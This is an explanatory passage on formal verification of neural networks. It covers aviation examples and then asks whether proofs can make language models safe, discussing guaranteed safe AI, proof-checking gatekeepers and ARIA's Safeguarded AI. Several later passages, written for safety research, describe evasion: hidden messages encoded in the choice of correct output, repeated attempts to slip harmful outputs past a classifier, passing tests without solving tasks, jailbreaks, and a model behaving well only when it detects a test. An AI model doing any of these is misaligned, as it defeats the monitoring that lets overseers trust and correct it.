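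The formal method uses the fact that the reference distance increases with quantities such as speed. Suppose a box covers landing speeds from 60 to 62 metres per second, and the reference model gives 1,500 metres at 62, so the reference distance is at most 1,500 metres anywhere in the box. If the verifier proves that the network's output never falls below 1,520 metres there, the network is safe for the whole box. If it can only prove 1,480 metres, it raises an alarm, which may be false because the reference distance is shorter at 60 metres per second. Cutting the box in half tightens both the upper bound on the reference distance and the lower bound on the network's output.

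The networks with these guarantees were less accurate. The best shifted network had a mean squared error of 94, compared with about 5 for the unshifted ones. In a separate test on industrial data, a network that Airbus researchers trained to over-estimate with a formal guarantee had a root-mean-square error of 445.7, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary network. An estimate that is far too long makes the system warn pilots about runways that are long enough, so a developer who removes the verifier's alarms this way may create false alarms in the cockpit.

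Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, examined a related property called monotony. If a change such as a higher speed makes the real braking distance longer, it should never make the network's estimate shorter. Their method calculates lower and upper limits on the volume of the input space where the network breaks this rule, and running it for longer narrows the gap. Suppose the limits are 1% and 3%. The network then breaks the rule in at least 1% of the space, and another 2% is unresolved. If all inputs were equally likely, q would be at most 0.03. But real landings cluster around certain weights and speeds, so a safety case would have to count each region in proportion to its probability under the operational profile.

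Urban used a toy version of the problem, with six inputs and 12 ReLUs, to show how coverage depends on the abstract domain. The analysis checks whether one input can affect the decision to land. It splits the ranges of the other inputs into boxes until it can either settle each box or pass it to an exact second stage. The table shows the share of the input space that the analysis settled or passed on.

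| Abstract domain | Coarse boxes | Finer boxes | Time with finer boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 46.9% | 76.9% | 8.9 seconds |
| DeepPoly | 68.8% | 100% | 2.6 seconds |

The more precise domain was faster overall because it needed fewer splits. With full coverage, the analysis found a counterexample in which two inputs differed only in the forbidden quantity but led to different decisions. Urban also found that splitting can make the bounds worse. In one case DeepPoly gave a wider output range for part of the input space than for all of it, probably because the smaller ranges changed its choice of lower lines. A verifier can avoid this loss by also keeping the earlier bounds.

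### Bearing life

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a 2023 study in which the agency and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to Cofer's (2023) slides on the project, the work covered stability, robustness and monotonicity, with robustness including responses near the edge of the intended operating conditions. For a bearing, a natural monotonicity requirement is that stronger signs of wear should not increase the predicted life.

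The study concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of EASA's objectives for machine learning, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. Maintenance staff use the network's estimates on the ground, so there is time to discover an error before it endangers a flight. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether proofs would be enough for a network that controls an aircraft.

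Collins networks for this task also appear in the annual verification competition. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. As with ACAS Xu, the obstacle to a safety case was real violations, not false alarms. Small networks like these are typical of the cases where verification already works well. According to Ducoffe's talk, surrogate models have about 50,000 parameters, while Airbus's computer-vision networks have roughly 2 to 6 million or more.

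### What aviation standards ask of a proof

DO-333 supplements DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and explains how a developer can use formal analysis in place of some tests. It does not require a tool without false alarms. If the analysis cannot prove a requirement, the developer can test it instead. For the proofs themselves, DO-333 asks the developer to:

- write the model and the property in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning
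- justify that the method is sound
- state and justify every assumption, such as the range of an input or how the processor behaves
- show that a property proved on the source code also holds for the program that runs on the aircraft.

Neural network verifiers meet the first demand fairly well, because a network is a mathematical function. The other demands are harder to meet. Rounding and bugs undermine the claim of soundness, and Ducoffe warns that the usual tools don't assure that a property still holds once engineers install the network on board.

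Developers also have to show that their requirements are complete and that the software contains nothing unintended. They can trace each part of an ordinary program to a requirement, but they cannot do this with a network, because its training data determine the weights and no individual weight implements a particular requirement. Even a proof of every listed property does not show that the list is complete or that the network contains nothing unintended.

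EASA has been developing separate guidance for machine learning. In 2024 it published the second issue of its concept paper on systems that assist people or work alongside them. Cofer describes formal methods as an anticipated way to meet some of the paper's objectives. EASA also funded a research project on whether training data are representative, how well models perform on new data, and how robust they are, and it uses the results in its rulemaking. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, and planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas.

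A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing a matching process standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. Without an adopted standard, developers have to agree with the authority on what evidence to supply for each project.

No general rule sets what share of inputs must be proved for an aircraft to be approved. NASA (2024) lists the kinds of evidence needed to assure learned components in aircraft, but not how much is enough for a given level of risk. A developer with q = 0.02 can calculate a bound and defend its assumptions, but the authority still has to decide whether the bound is acceptable.

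## Do such arguments extend to general-purpose language models?

In aviation, engineers can usually write down what a network must do. A braking-distance network, for example, must never give a shorter distance than the reference model. Developers of general-purpose language models want to show something like "this model does not help anyone cause serious harm", but nobody has yet turned that into a formula.

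### A false alarm needs a property

Local robustness can be written as a formula, so every alarm about it is either false or indicates a real violation, even if nobody knows which. "No serious harm" has no formal statement yet that a verifier could try to prove, so its false-alarm rate is undefined.

A developer can define the rate by choosing a substitute property. Nazeri and colleagues accept anything that labels an answer as harmful or harmless, such as a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. But the substitute may match real harm poorly. Suppose a model answers 1,000 chemistry questions, and 10 of the answers are dangerous. A word list flags 60 answers, including 8 of the dangerous ones. All 60 are real violations by the word list's standard, so even a perfect verifier would report 52 harmless answers and miss 2 dangerous ones.

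*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses several more careful definitions of harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a direct definition needs a detailed model of the world. A rule that the language model must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful avoids this, but requires a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. A measurable proxy may track harm well in normal use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Developers can also try to learn the definition from human judgements, but such data usually fit many different definitions, and the learned one is generally too opaque to inspect.

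Even with a precise property, there are too many prompts to check one by one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt. It proposes replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a fixed number of states, which existing tools can analyse.

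The method covers one-layer transformers, and the automaton only approximates the model. A statistical test checks whether the two produce nearly the same distribution of texts. Even if the differences in probability sum to at most 0.01, an automaton that never produces a harmful text could represent a model that does so 0.5% of the time. The construction also needs a table with a row for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a maximum length of two tokens already requires about 2.5 billion rows.

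### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless think that powerful AI systems need proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues call their family of proposals "guaranteed safe AI" and build it from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a proof or a bound on the probability that the system violates the specification.

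This verification requires a world model because harm happens after the network produces an output, and the verifier has to determine what that output would lead to. The verification in earlier sections didn't need one because the property concerned only a network's inputs and outputs.

No world model is exact, so the proposal again uses over-approximation. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction can be true, but its imprecision produces the same kind of false alarm as before. If the real temperature never exceeds 42 degrees and the specification requires it to stay below 45, the system is safe, but the verifier cannot prove it.

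People are much harder to model than temperatures. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. A larger set is more likely to include what the person does, but the verifier can then prove fewer outputs safe.

The world model may also be wrong. If the chance of this is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000. Proponents therefore suggest verifying a system for a short period, and shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode if nobody can renew the proof.

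### Verifying the output instead of the model

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only form of control that a more intelligent system cannot get around, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. They do not expect anyone to verify a language model, whose workings they call "far too messy". Instead, AI systems would write ordinary programs with proofs of their safety, and secure hardware would run only programs that have such a proof. People would keep control of the specification.

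This approach checks the model's output instead of the model itself. The model can compute its answer in any way, but a small program called a gatekeeper releases the answer only if it comes with a valid proof. The check therefore doesn't depend on the model's size.

A false alarm now means that the gatekeeper rejects a safe output. This can happen because the language model did not find a proof in time, or because the world model is too loose for any proof to exist. In the first case, the language model can try again with a different output. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of producing an output that it can prove safe, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 97% of the time. When the output is a program, the language model can keep rewriting it until the proof succeeds, whereas Astrée's makers could not ask Airbus to rewrite its code library.

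Repeated attempts are safe only because the proof check is sound. If the check were instead a classifier that missed 1% of harmful outputs at random, a model that submitted 100 harmful outputs would get at least one past it 63% of the time. A sound proof checker has no such random misses, although repeated attempts may still find a gap in the specification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview about a British research programme, Dalrymple says that a model in training can learn to pass a set of test cases without solving the problem, but that this is much harder with a proof checker, which only accepts solutions proved correct in all cases.

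A correct output could also carry a hidden message. If eight programs all meet the specification, the choice between them can convey three bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only one, so that the model can only give it or decline. This closes the channel, but it also rejects every safe answer to a problem with several solutions. A weaker rule would limit how much information the choice can carry.

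For machinery, Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler backup. The verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps, so it does not have to prove that every action is safe in the long run. If it cannot prove that the backup could do this, it gives the backup control. A false alarm then reduces performance somewhat, because the backup takes over unnecessarily.

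### Can anyone trust the world model?

Ammann was answering two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools, and that treating its arithmetic as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant. Ammann largely agrees, and replies that the guarantees were never meant to cover large models.

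Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that somebody still has to show that a world model matches reality, and that this effort might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann answers that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. Building a formal model at least means writing them down where others can check them, and a monitor can then flag observations that contradict them.

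The two sides disagree most concretely about DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should not run without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replies that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. According to Ammann, the critics assume that predicting how dangerous a virus is requires simulating the whole body molecule by molecule.

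Ammann suggests a cruder test, which would show that a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. The test would involve checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. It would not require predicting how ill anyone would become, but it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Such a therapy does break the rule against entering cells, so flagging it is not strictly a false alarm, but a patient who needs it loses just as much as if it were. Ammann would therefore allow a flagged sequence if scientists had an antibody that could neutralise it.

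In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro describes a simpler version in which a safety board lists the permitted sequences. The proof then concerns only whether the machine can make anything not on the list, which is an engineering question.

| What the gatekeeper must establish | Safe output that it rejects |
|---|---|
| The DNA sequence is on the approved list | a harmless sequence that the board has not reviewed |
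| The DNA sequence cannot help anything enter human cells | a useful gene therapy |
| The backup controller can still recover | a recoverable action without a proof |
| The program meets its specification | a correct program without a proof |

In the first two rows, the list is easy to check but rejects all new sequences, while the biological rule can accept them but needs a sound model of how proteins interact.

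No comparable rule is in sight for conversation. Another commenter asked how anybody would over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model in which people might do anything after reading an answer would be sound, but no answer could be proved safe with it, so it would be as useless as a verifier that always returns "unknown". A critic who had been offered co-authorship of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doubted that anyone could build sound approximations that avoid this problem. The critic also complained that advocates exclude natural language when discussing what is feasible, yet cite the dangers of current AI when arguing that guarantees are necessary.

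In the best-known defence of guaranteed safe AI, Ammann concedes that the approach does not look promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. Ammann considers it better suited to power grids, supply chains and other systems that science already describes well.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, raise a more abstract problem. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can meet all three definitions.

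The question "Will you avoid answering yes to this question?" illustrates the conflict. If the system answers yes, its claim is false because it has not avoided answering yes. If it answers no, it claims that it will answer yes, which is also false. A safe system therefore has to abstain, but anybody who trusts it can then see that the correct answer was yes. The result depends on the words "never" and "always", and a system that occasionally declined a contrived question could still be very useful.

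### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful systems should act only through gatekeepers.

The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into developing the tools.

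ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme then dropped a planned funding round for applications such as power grids and factories. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and this proved wrong. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that other people can run without one. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, accepts that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it.

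The new priority is cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A programme by DARPA, the US military research agency, is a good precedent. Its verified components, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the work needed to prove software secure grew quickly with its size, and ARIA hopes that AI will change this.

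This work mostly verifies what AI produces. It also covers neural networks that are parts of larger systems, such as a controller for a power grid. For these networks, the revised plan lists abstract interpretation and branch and bound among the ways to obtain evidence. It also proposes neural certificates, which are mathematical objects that a network learns and that imply a property such as stability. A certificate can be hard to find but is much easier to check.

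Ammann expects that, as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore also developing tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, and studying how groups with different interests could agree on an acceptable risk. Another open problem is how outsiders can know that a proof applies to the system they are using. For example, a customer of an online chatbot cannot see which model is answering.

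### What a safety case for a language model rests on

A developer who wants to release a language model still has to argue that it is safe enough. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the usual evidence as independent testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Neither involves sound verification of the network. They note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

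A developer can avoid specifying harmless behaviour by arguing that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic's 2023 safety levels allow for this argument. A model at the second level may give some instructions on biological weapons, for example, as long as they are unreliable or no more useful than what a search engine finds. A model at the third level substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse. The evidence for the lower level is that testers tried to get dangerous help from the model and failed. As with a failed attack on an image classifier, this does not prove that a better attempt would also fail. Once a model has the ability, the argument no longer applies, and the developer must show that the model or its safeguards will prevent misuse.

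For a language model with no proofs, q is 1, so the bound qf from the previous section is just the failure rate that tests can establish. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contained no harmful answer, a service with a million conversations a day could still produce up to about 1,000 harmful answers daily.

Combining several safeguards can lower this figure if they fail independently. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful request in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But if the second filter also misses half the requests that the first one misses, both will miss one in 2,000. Users trying to get past the filters will look for requests that both miss.

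Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide what they call a positive safety case, with quantified guarantees based on tests, theory or both. They compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, before engineers understood the theory better, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within the decade. Their example of a guarantee from testing is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene. They say its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. "Probably" is weak here, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of passing the same test. With 95% confidence, one could claim only a rate below three per million miles.

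Such figures are also valid only if the system meets the same conditions in use as in testing. For self-driving cars, those conditions could change if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to the cars. A language model could behave differently in use even without such a change, if it recognised signs of a test and behaved well only when they were present. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this.
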